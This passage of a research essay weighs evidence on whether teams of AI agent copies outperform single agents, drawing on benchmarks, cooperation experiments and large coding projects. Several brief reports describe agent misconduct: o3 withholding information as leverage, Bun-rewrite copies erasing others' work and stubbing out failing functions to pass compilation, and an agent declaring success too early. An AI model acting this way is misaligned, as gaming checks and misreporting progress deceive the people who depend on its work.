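Mieczkowski and colleagues measured speed, while *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured how many tasks agents completed. The study tested 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a benchmark and a way of organising the agents. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the most capable were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026).

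A single agent served as the baseline for four kinds of team:

- Independent agents work alone, and a program joins their outputs together.
- In a centralised team, a coordinating agent hands out subtasks, checks the results and combines them.
- In a decentralised team, all the agents debate with one another until they agree.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator and also lets its members talk to each other.

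The table gives the single agent's success rate, averaged over the models, and the relative change with three of the teams.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (an entry-level analyst's work) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts across websites) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
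| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% | – |
| PlanCraft (making objects in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

Using a team had an average effect of −0.3% across all the benchmarks and kinds of team, but the effect varied greatly. Agents with a coordinator completed 63.1% of the financial tasks, compared with 34.9% for one agent. Independent agents completed 17.0% of the PlanCraft tasks, compared with 56.8% for one agent.

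The records of individual runs suggest why. To assess a merger, one agent can study news and regulation, another the company's official filings, and a third the effect on its operations. None needs the others' findings until the coordinator combines them. A single agent did these searches one after another and didn't get far enough with any of them.

To make a wall in PlanCraft, an agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. In the centralised team, one agent handled the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. Looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could see the inventory, so only the third agent had anything useful to do, and the team used up its budget on messages.

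Software tasks fell between these extremes, with every kind of team doing slightly worse than a single agent. *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, also reports that two models working together did worse than one. But Kim and colleagues ran only 20 tasks per configuration on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, so each score is uncertain by about 20 percentage points.

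The study tried to give every configuration the same total computation, so it addresses whether a customer with $10 to spend should use one agent or several. A developer with spare chips has a different choice, because a second copy would bring its own computation. Even if four agents with a quarter of the tokens each do worse than one agent with all of them, four agents with the full amount each might do better. Karnofsky's argument relies on extra copies of this second kind. The losses in the table are therefore evidence against splitting a budget, and much weaker evidence against adding copies.

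It isn't clear how equal the budgets were. Kim and colleagues write that all configurations had the same number of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per attempt on average. But they also report that centralised teams succeeded about as often as single agents overall, with less than a third as many successes per token, which is possible only if the teams used more tokens. If they did, the comparison favoured the teams, and their losses are stronger evidence against them than they seem.

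The tasks were also short. A single agent needed about seven turns of reasoning and response, and everything it learned fitted easily into its context. None of the six benchmarks tests a project with millions of lines of code, which would not fit in one agent's context however large its token budget. A team of agents might complete such a project even though a single agent could not.

The independent teams also don't show what happens when many copies attempt a problem separately and a verifier picks the best answer, because the program that joined their outputs didn't compare them, hold a vote or run any tests.

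### The apparent ceiling at 45%

Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their results to predict when a team would help. In this model, extra agents help on tasks where a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time and hurt on tasks where it succeeds more often. If this holds generally, teams of copies will become less useful as AI models improve, because a single copy will pass 45% on more tasks.

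The evidence for the ceiling is weaker than the journal title suggests. The statistical model tests 19 effects at once, so some may look real by chance. After a standard correction for this, the interaction between the single agent's success rate and the number of agents, which is the basis for the ceiling, was only suggestive. The result that passed the correction is that success rates are generally higher on tasks where a single agent does well, which would be true with or without a ceiling. Kim and colleagues nevertheless call the ceiling their most robust finding.

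The type of task could also explain much of the pattern. PlanCraft, where a single agent scores high, has strictly sequential tasks, while Finance Agent, where a single agent scores low, has tasks that can be divided. With only six benchmarks, it is hard to separate the two explanations. Two results in the table don't fit the 45% rule. Decentralised teams gained on Workbench, although one agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time, and centralised teams lost on Terminal-Bench, although one agent succeeded only 34.4% of the time. But the rule matched the results for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

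Kim and colleagues' full statistical model explains about 37% of the variation in success among configurations not used to fit it (R² = 0.373). A much simpler version, which uses only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explains 36%, so detailed measurements of messages, duplication and errors add almost nothing to the prediction. The full model does better at choosing between ways of organising the agents, and picks the best one in 87% of the configurations left out. But those configurations come from the same six benchmarks as the ones used to fit the model, and it predicts success rates poorly on benchmarks left out of the fitting entirely.

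### Whether copies help each other

Bostrom expected copies with a common goal to avoid the rivalries that hold back human groups. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested ten copies of one model in a setting where cooperation was easy. The copies started with different pieces of information from a set of 100. Each copy always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces, most of which other copies held. A public list showed which copies held which pieces. Over 20 rounds, copies could request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks without limit or penalty. Every copy had instructions to maximise the group's total revenue.

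A simple program that always asked, always shared and submitted immediately completed 204 tasks. Ten copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 161, and ten of Claude Sonnet 4 completed 132. OpenAI's o3 completed only 34, a third as many as the weaker o3-mini. Across the eight models tested, general ability didn't predict how many tasks the copies completed.

The researchers then automated half of the exchange. When the automated half answered every request truthfully, o3 reached 95% of the program's score, so it understood the game. When the automated half sent all the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15%. In its private notes, o3 often wrote about keeping information as leverage, and called one piece "a great bargaining chip". A copy earned revenue only from the tasks it submitted, so it gained nothing by either sharing or withholding information.

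The second of these tests may measure more than willingness to share, because some models may have coped badly with so many messages. When the system sent requests automatically, which should help a team, o3-mini's score fell from 50% to 17%.

Identical weights didn't make these copies good partners by default, but small changes fixed much of the failure. A bonus for each piece shared, worth a tenth as much as a task, nearly tripled o3's output. Telling GPT-5-mini the best procedure (ask for what you need, send what others ask for, submit immediately) doubled its output. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may need less help.

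Yadav and colleagues also doubled the number of copies to 20. Each new copy came with its own tasks and computation, so this test resembles a developer adding copies more closely than an equal-budget test does. The simple program's score rose from 204 to 400.

| Model | Tasks with 10 copies | Tasks with 20 copies | Share of the program's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 293 | 79% → 73% |
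| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 204 | 65% → 51% |
| o3-mini | 103 | 187 | 50% → 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84 | 82 | 41% → 20% |
| o3 | 34 | 73 | 17% → 18% |

Doubling the number of copies from ten to twenty raised total output for seven of the eight models, but the share of possible output they achieved fell for six. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share fell fairly little, and its gain in total output corresponds to a k of about 0.86. For Claude Sonnet 4, k was about 0.63. DeepSeek-R1's total output did not rise.

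The paper also reports a far steeper drop in efficiency, from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This seems to come from a change in how efficiency was calculated. The figure for ten copies is the share of ready tasks the copies submitted, while the figure for 20 copies equals their total output divided by 400.

### How teams lose work

A single agent has everything it has read and done in one context, while members of a team have to share what they know through messages, which leave things out. A copy that has spent an hour on a program may know why an obvious shortcut fails but forget to mention it. A good coordinator can more than make up for this. In the study by Kim and colleagues, single agents left out something already established in roughly 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 8% for centralised teams. Starting every member from a full copy of one session would also mean they have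 less to tell each other.

Copies also duplicate each other's work, especially when they start from similar instructions and think alike. Kim and colleagues report redundancy scores of 0.41 to 0.50 for their teams. They describe the score in one place as the share of subtasks that several agents performed and in another as the similarity of the agents' outputs. Some overlap is useful because one copy can catch another's mistake, but beyond a certain point it only wastes tokens.

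Conflicting edits arise when two copies change something they share. The copies that Mieczkowski and colleagues left to organise themselves often overwrote each other's files without noticing. If each copy has its own workspace, as in the tests by Tian and colleagues, conflicts can still arise when the work is merged. Letting only one copy edit each file prevents overwriting, but the others then have to wait for that copy.

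Errors spread when one copy relies on another's mistake. Kim and colleagues estimate that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times, compared with 1 for a single agent. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' records, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, so they don't mean that independent teams failed 17 times as often. The share of tasks that failed rose by less than a fifth, from about 53% with a single agent to 63% with independent teams, and hardly changed with centralised ones. The amplification figures also didn't help to predict success in a statistical model that included other factors.

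Checking seems to reduce factual errors. Teams whose members checked each other's work made about 23% fewer factual errors than single agents, while teams whose members worked independently made about 5% more. But more communication can also cause problems. Hybrid teams, which had both a coordinator and direct contact between members, misread messages or clashed over tasks in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% for teams with only a coordinator.

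Copies that work together have to exchange messages, and the number of pairs that might need to talk grows much faster than the number of copies. Among n copies there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 28 for eight copies, 496 for 32, and about 45 billion for the 300,000 copies in *AI 2027*. If everyone reports to one coordinator, 32 copies need only 31 connections, but the coordinator has to read all their reports. Very large groups would presumably need layers of coordinators, as companies have layers of managers, and each layer would shorten and perhaps distort what it passes on.

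Kim and colleagues found that the total number of turns grew with roughly the 1.7th power of team size. Extending their curve to ten agents gives about 157 turns, compared with seven for one agent. If ten agents shared 4,800 tokens, each turn would have about 30 tokens, or a sentence or two. If each copy had its own computation instead, the turns could be longer, but the group would still devote more and more of its effort to communication as it grew.

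In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Frederick Brooks argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because newcomers need training and everyone has more colleagues to talk to. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) looked for a similar effect among AI agents. They had between one and 32 agents, running on a version of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, build eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system.

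As the team grew, total tokens rose throughout, while tokens per agent fell until the team reached about eight agents and then rose again. Wu and colleagues call eight the most efficient size, but tokens per agent can't establish that alone, since an agent may use few tokens simply because it has little to do. They didn't report the applications' quality or completion time at each team size. The study therefore shows that larger teams use more tokens, but it doesn't show that they finish later, as Brooks claimed.

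Wu and colleagues also tried one of Brooks's remedies, a "surgical team" in which specialists work under a single lead. On five applications, the team completed 86% of the required functions on average, compared with 82% for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. With only five applications, that difference could easily be chance. The team used about as many tokens as Claude Code but took a third longer.

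### Training models to coordinate

Most of these experiments used models that had not been trained for teamwork. The researchers prompted them to coordinate and chose how the teams were organised. People are often poor at managing others until they have practised, and a developer can give a model far more practice than any manager gets.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, used reinforcement learning to train its Kimi K2.5 model to manage other agents, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of the field. Creating a subagent is one of the actions available to the model, like searching the web, so training can teach it when to split a task and when to continue alone. In principle, this could prevent the kind of pointless division that hurt teams on PlanCraft.

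Such training must avoid rewarding a coordinator just for starting, say, 50 subagents, which might wait for one another or do nothing useful. Moonshot AI penalises this fake parallelism with a measure called "critical steps", which, judging by the name, is the length of the longest chain of steps that must happen in sequence. For ten subagents that each take 20 steps, that chain is 20 steps long if they work at the same time and 200 if they take turns.

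Moonshot AI reports that K2.5 can direct up to 100 subagents over 1,500 steps, and that its successor, K2.6, can direct up to 300 over 4,000 steps. These figures don't measure how much faster the swarm works than a single agent or whether it solves more tasks. The survey found no other company that had publicly described training a coordinator this way, and notes that Moonshot AI hasn't released enough detail for others to reproduce the work.

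An independent test suggests that training a model to use many agents doesn't necessarily save more time. *SwarmBench* (2026) had several models direct subagents and measured how much of the work ran in parallel and how much time this saved. Kimi K2.5 ran the most work in parallel but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly less. The time saved depended on whether the coordinator avoided needless waiting and repetition. This is consistent with Amdahl's law, since running more agents at once doesn't speed up the steps that all of them are waiting for.

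Training has also helped some teams solve more problems. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) trained a small model to divide problems and send the parts to a pool of other models and tools in parallel. This system averaged 70.5 on mathematics, science and other tests, while the best single model scored 66.9 with a majority vote over several attempts. A version of the coordinator that had only learned from examples scored 63.4, so reinforcement learning added about 7 points.

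The gain depended on mixing models. When the coordinator directed copies of a single model, the score fell to 65.5, slightly below the score from voting. The comparison isn't exact, because the copies and the vote used different models. Still, the result is not evidence that coordinated copies beat separate attempts, and it fits the finding that models with the same training tend to make the same mistakes.

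A team's output can also be used to train its members. *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving* (2026) had models collaborate, trained each one on the group's output, and then had the trained models collaborate again. Across 15 kinds of task, the individual models improved by 8.0% on average, and the teams by 14.9% over the original teams. The trained models also solved some problems the original ones had struggled with.

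Here the gain comes from new weights, so copies benefit even when they work alone. This is close to the pooled learning Bostrom imagined, although it requires a round of training each time. A developer could afford to run an expensive, wasteful team for this purpose, because it would pay for the team's work only once.

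## What large groups of agents have built in practice

Controlled experiments on teams of agents have mostly used short tasks. Companies have also run groups of agents on much larger projects, some with hundreds of agents at once. The people who built four of these systems have described them in detail. One system answers research questions, another wrote a compiler, a third moved a large program to a new language, and the fourth built a web browser. Each case raises the question of whether one copy could have done the same work with more time.

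### A handful of agents that search the web

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the research feature of its assistant, Claude. A lead agent plans the search and hands parts of it to subagents, usually three to five at a time and more than ten for complex questions. Each subagent searches with its own context and returns a condensed result. The lead agent then decides whether to search further, and another agent matches the finished report's claims to their sources.

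On Anthropic's internal test, this multi-agent system outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. The gain is relative, so it could mean a rise from 10% to 19% or from 50% to 95%. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The group split up the search and found the answer, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

The group also used far more tokens. A single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a group uses about 15 times as many, nearly four times the single agent's total. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, Anthropic found that the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the 90.2% gain may therefore come from using more tokens. When Kim and colleagues tried to hold computation equal on a similar test, a team with a coordinator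 did no better than one agent.

One copy with more time and a good note-taking system could probably answer many of the same questions. It would need the notes because its context would fill up. Even Anthropic's lead agent saves its plan to a file in case its context passes 200,000 tokens. But one copy would keep the user waiting longer. Anthropic reports that searching in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions.

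People designed the division of labour, and their early attempts went badly. Some lead agents started 50 subagents for a simple question. When one lead agent asked for research on the semiconductor shortage without dividing up the topic, one subagent studied the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Human testers also noticed that the agents passed over academic papers in favour of low-quality pages written to rank well in search engines.

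In 2025, Anthropic thought that most coding divided less well than research. The three larger groups all wrote software.

### Sixteen agents and a compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini describes how he had 16 copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler from scratch in early 2026. A compiler translates code written by people into instructions a processor can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the copies produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working version of Linux for three families of processor, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

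No agent directed the others. Each worked on its own copy of the code and claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second pick another. When a session ended, a new one started with an empty context, and the agent had to learn the state of the project from notes written in earlier sessions.

Running sixteen agents in parallel worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. But sixteen agents were no more useful than one when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel was a single pass-or-fail test, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes.

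Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler. His new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the selected files weren't the problem. If it failed, the program could narrow the search by compiling some of those files with GCC instead. Each agent could then look for different bugs in different files. In terms of Amdahl's law, Carlini had increased the share of the work that could be done in parallel, which helped more at that point than adding any number of agents could have.

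One copy would have taken at most about seven months to do the same project (16 agents × 14 days), if it could maintain the same quality. The sessions did not have to run at the same time, since each one started afresh from written notes. Carlini gave some agents special roles, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation, but one copy could have taken these roles in turn.

Extra copies would probably not have removed the compiler's defects. The compiler relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on PC processors, because its own code for that stage exceeded 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. Even with every optimisation on, it produces slower programs than GCC does with every optimisation off. Carlini tried hard to fix several such problems, but new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked. Changing the model made a much bigger difference. Earlier Opus 4 models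 could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project.

Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that the compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the code and was generally impressed. One point Willison highlights from the review is that AI is taking over the work of rewriting and translating existing programs.

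### Sixty-four agents and the Bun rewrite

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one such translation. Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs outside a web browser, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner created it in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand. Forgetting to release memory wastes it, and releasing it twice can crash the program. Rust's compiler catches many of these mistakes, but Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner thought a rewrite would take about a year for three engineers who knew the code.

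He translated the code from Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026, using about 50 automated workflows and a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He spent three hours discussing with Claude how to write Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other copies. After a trial on three files, the workflows moved on to all 1,448.

In a typical workflow, one copy wrote the code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied the corrections. At the peak, 16 of these groups, or 64 copies, ran at once. The reviewers saw only the changed code, without the writer's reasoning. In one case, the new code passed memory to a library that would need it later, then released that memory immediately. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer caught the mistake. Copies of one model can therefore catch some of each other's errors when they have different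 contexts and instructions. Sumner doesn't say what share of errors the reviewers missed.

Two minutes into the full run, some copies also used version-control commands that set aside or erased other copies' unfinished work. Sumner couldn't give each copy its own workspace because the disk was too small, so he had Claude ban those commands and split the work between four workspaces. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, some copies replaced the failing functions with empty placeholders. He changed the reviewers' instructions and let the workflows repair the code.

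The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. At Ord's rate of $120 an hour, three engineers working 2,000 hours each would cost $720,000. The $165,000 excludes Sumner's time, which he spent mostly watching the workflows, and the work after the merge, including 11 rounds of security review. The figure of three engineer-years is Sumner's own guess, and he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.

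Sumner merged the new version after it passed every existing test on all six platforms. It still introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work and then broke), all of which the team has since fixed. One arose because the copies translated a check word for word, but Rust removes that kind of check from released software, along with any work done inside it. As a result, a feature that refreshes web pages during development worked in test builds but failed for some users. About 4% of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't guarantee memory safety as it usually does. The new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has run on it since June.

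A single copy might have needed up to 704 days (64 × 11), or nearly two years. It could have done both the writing and the reviewing in separate sessions, so the method didn't require many copies at once. But running many copies made the rewrite fast enough to be worth doing. During a long rewrite, the team would have had to stop improving Bun or keep translating its latest changes, and Sumner says they would never have accepted a year of that.

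### Hundreds of agents and a web browser

Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, ran the largest group. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents worked for close to a week on a new web browser and wrote more than a million lines of code. He says they used trillions of tokens but doesn't give the cost in money. Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, describes thousands of parallel agents, whereas Lin writes that most runs peaked at several hundred.

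In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin explains how Cursor arrived at its design. He started with a single agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote good code in small pieces but lost track of the project and often declared success far too early. Newer OpenAI models did better and could build a simple browser, but he judged that a single agent would take far too long to build a complete one.

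He then tried 20 agents of equal rank, which used a shared file to record who was doing what. Only one agent could change the file at a time, and agents held on to it for too long or failed to release it. The 20 agents got through as much work as one to three agents would. That puts k, the exponent for how well copies combine, between 0 and 0.37. The agents also chose small, safe changes, and none took on a difficult part of the browser.

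In the design that worked for Cursor, a planner divides the project into tasks and can appoint other planners for parts of it. Workers carry out the tasks in their own copies of the code, without talking to one another. When a worker finishes, it sends the planner that assigned the task a report, including any concerns or unexpected findings. At its peak, this system saved about 1,000 changes to the code per hour. Cursor had also tried an agent that checked and combined everyone's work, but removed it because hundreds of workers were waiting for it.

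Cursor gave up some correctness to reach that speed. When Lin required every change to be free of errors, a single typo could stop the whole group as many agents rushed to fix it. He decided to tolerate a small, steady number of errors and suggests that such a project needs a clean-up before release.

Nobody intervened during the week-long run, but Lin had revised the agents' instructions between runs, and omissions in those instructions still caused problems. An early version of the browser had a structure that could not be expanded into a full browser. Agents borrowed existing software components for parts they were meant to write themselves, and some of their code wasted memory or froze. Cursor never intended other people to use the browser, and its chief executive, Michael Truell, said that it "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*).

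If 300 agents worked for a week without waste, one agent would need almost six years to do the same work. It is unclear whether one agent could stay on course for that long. Lin's first attempt suggests not, but he used a different model and a much simpler setup.

Cursor's other experiments produced more useful software. Agents spent over three weeks moving Cursor's own code from one web framework to another, and the result passed automatic checks but still needed careful human review. In another experiment, a single long-running agent made video rendering 25 times faster in a product under development. Cursor merged that code and, unlike with the browser, planned to release it.

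### Comparing the projects with one long run

| Project | Agents at once | Time | Reported cost | Time for one agent, if no work was wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research system | usually 3 to 5 subagents | minutes | about 15 times the tokens of a chat | probably hours |
| Carlini's compiler | 16 | two weeks | just under $20,000 | up to 7 months |
| Sumner's port of Bun | 64 at peak | 11 days | about $165,000 | up to 2 years |
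| Cursor's browser | several hundred at peak | about a week | trillions of tokens | about 6 years for 300 agents |

The last column multiplies the number of agents by the time they took, except in the first row. This calculation assumes every agent was busy throughout, so it probably overstates how long one agent would need to do the same work. It also leaves out the chance that a lone agent would lose track of the task.

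None of the builders tested a single agent with the same model, tests and total number of tokens, and as much time as it needed. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of each result came from the number of agents and how much came from the model, the budget or the engineer who kept adjusting the set-up. Each engineer also revised the method after watching it fail on a single project, so the final version might work less well on others.

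These four projects show that large groups of agents can sometimes produce working software, which was still in doubt when Anthropic described its research system in 2025. But we can't tell from them how often such projects succeed, because the builders chose which projects to attempt and which to write about, and there is no count of the failures. Anthropic and Cursor sell products that benefit from impressive demonstrations, and a company whose agents spent $165,000 on a rewrite that didn't work would have little reason to publish the details. All of the accounts do, however, describe false starts and remaining defects.

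In these four projects, people decided how the agents would work together. METR's August 2026 investigation found hundreds of agents coordinating though no one had asked them to.

### Why existing tests made the work divisible

Carlini and Sumner both started with a large set of tests that people had already written, which most new projects lack. Bun's suite makes more than a million individual checks. It is written in TypeScript rather than Zig, so it could test the Rust version without changes. Carlini collected established test suites for C compilers.

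A test suite divides one large goal into many small ones. "Write a compiler" is hard to split between 16 agents, but each agent can take a different failing test. An agent can tell from its own test whether it has finished, without asking the others. Running the whole suite after a merge shows whether its work has broken another agent's. In the two days after Bun's first full test run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

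Sumner's agents could also use compiler errors in this way. After they translated all the files, the Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors. A workflow grouped the errors by the part of the program they came from and divided them among the 64 copies.

The old program also helped because its developers had already made most of the decisions that the copies would otherwise have had to agree on. Sumner told the agents to keep the structure of the Zig code. Cursor's agents had no existing program to translate. Their early instructions were to implement the written standards for the web, and some spent their time on features that hardly any website uses.

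Tests only measure what their authors thought to check. Carlini's compiler passed nearly all of its tests but still produced slow programs, and a suite with a million checks missed all 19 of Bun's known regressions. Carlini warns that a project can look finished when all its tests pass, but usually isn't. Agents could write tests for a project that has none, but a copy that has misunderstood what the user wants may write the same misunderstanding into the test.

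### Human review as a limit

In ordinary companies, people still check much of what agents write. A programmer submits a set of changes as a pull request, and colleagues normally review it before merging it into the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that in June 2025 set out to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. The researchers had records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers.

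The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers submitted an average of 44.3 pull requests each in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. Some of that rise came from changes that affected the whole company. To account for these, He et al. compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, and they estimate that AI use raised output by a factor of 1.46. Developers chose when and how much to use the tools, so this estimate may partly reflect existing differences between heavy users and other developers.

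Review did not keep pace:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests across the company | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| Developers acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

On these figures, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The company avoided a review queue mainly by letting AI do more of the checking. If it had required people to review every change carefully, the speed of its reviewers would have limited its output, however many agents were writing code.

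He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that merged fell from 91% to 85%, and developers did not have to undo a larger share of their changes. So by the company's own measure, the extra work got finished. But these signals can miss security holes and code that will be hard to maintain, and the study did not measure what the extra code was worth. AI use raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

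Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's spending on Claude Code per developer rose about twentyfold while pull requests rose 1.7-fold, so it spent more than ten times as much on Claude Code per pull request.

Studies differ on whether agents' work waits longer for approval. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared pull requests from five coding agents with pull requests from people. The agents' requests merged faster on average, perhaps because they tended to be smaller and more focused, although those from four of the five agents drew more comments. A study by He and colleagues found that AI-written changes spent longer in review after accounting for the author, the month and the size of the change.

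### From more code to finished work

Merged code does not always become a product that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to a summary by the MIT Sloan School of Management. Downloads did not rise to match. Releases are a rough measure, since a developer can put more improvements into each one, but the flat demand suggests that much of the extra code added little that users wanted.

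Better models may not close this gap by themselves. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) counted the pull requests each developer opened per week that were merged within seven days, and found no increase when models were upgraded. Benchmarks usually score predefined tasks that can be checked automatically, while developers also have to decide what to build and get colleagues to accept it.

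Outside programming, models often do most of a job but get part of it wrong. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks built around projects that last several weeks. The models work from thousands of scattered emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5 scored best, but it met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met half the requirements.

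Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion with its own work. *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes an Epoch AI researcher's earlier attempt to automate parts of his job, using three tasks that people at the institute had done. In November 2026, the institute tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities. Even these two fell short of the standard it expects of an employee.

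A model that falls short of that standard can still be useful to someone who corrects its work. But a company that runs a thousand copies gets a thousand pieces of work that need correcting, and must either find enough people to do it or rely on other copies. Sumner could trust his copies because he had a million automatic checks on their work, but there are rarely such checks for a research report or a business plan.

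## Whether more AI researchers would speed up AI research

Forecasters who expect copies to have fast and dramatic effects usually start with AI research. The 7 million digital workers that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2025 equal only 0.1% to 0.2% of the world's working-age population, but they far outnumber the people who develop the most advanced models. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, estimates that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people do AI software research, and that the vast majority of them don't work on state-of-the-art systems. If about 5,000 people work on those systems, 7 million copies with the same skills would outnumber them 1,400 to one. No current model has all of those skills, so the argument applies to a future system.

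### From more researchers to faster progress

Eth and Davidson imagine an AI system that can do every task in AI research and development. In 2025 they thought that the chips needed to train a leading model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each writing about ten words a second. They expected that number of copies to grow to many millions within a few years. They consider only improvements in software, which includes training methods, training data and the tools around a model, because developers can make them without waiting for new chips.

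They estimate that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months, and guess that the extra researchers might cut this to one or two months, making progress three to six times as fast. They also allow for a slower start, in which the first such system might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. In that case, 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. This resembles Ord's scenario. They expect the thinking time needed to fall soon afterwards.

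Whether progress keeps getting faster depends on how quickly discoveries become harder to make. In Forethought's toy model, each copy writes one research paper a month. Once the copies have written enough papers, software efficiency doubles, and the same chips can run twice as many copies. But the easiest discoveries come first, so each doubling takes more papers than the last.

| Copies at work | Papers needed, tripling each time | Time | Papers needed, rising by half each time | Time |
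|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

If each doubling requires three times as many papers as the one before, the number of papers needed grows faster than the number of copies, and progress slows. If each requires only one and a half times as many, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and the model predicts infinite progress within eight months. Physical limits would take effect before then, though nobody knows how soon.

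Outside the toy model, Eth and Davidson use r for the number of times software doubles when total research to date doubles. If r is above 1, progress accelerates even with a fixed set of chips, and they call this a software intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, progress slows, although it can be fast for a while. For example, if r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year.

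Data on human researchers gave values of r of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem. The image recognition estimate ranged from 0.8 to 2.4, so it is also consistent with progress slowing down. Eth and Davidson adjusted for gains that the data miss, which put r for AI software at about 1 to 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because the stock of chips would no longer be growing. Both adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and the final range includes both slowing progress and explosive growth.

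### When researchers duplicate each other's work

Suppose ten teams look for a cheaper way to train models, and three of them have the same idea. Two of those three have added nothing. Economists call this "stepping on toes". As *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines it, doubling the amount of parallel research then less than doubles the rate of progress. The usual formula is

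pace of progress ∝ L^λ

where L is the amount of research labour and λ (lambda) is at most 1. If λ is 1, a hundred times as many researchers make progress a hundred times as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only ten times as fast, because 100^0.5 is 10. Doubling the pace would take four times as many researchers, and 1,400 times as many would raise it about 37-fold.

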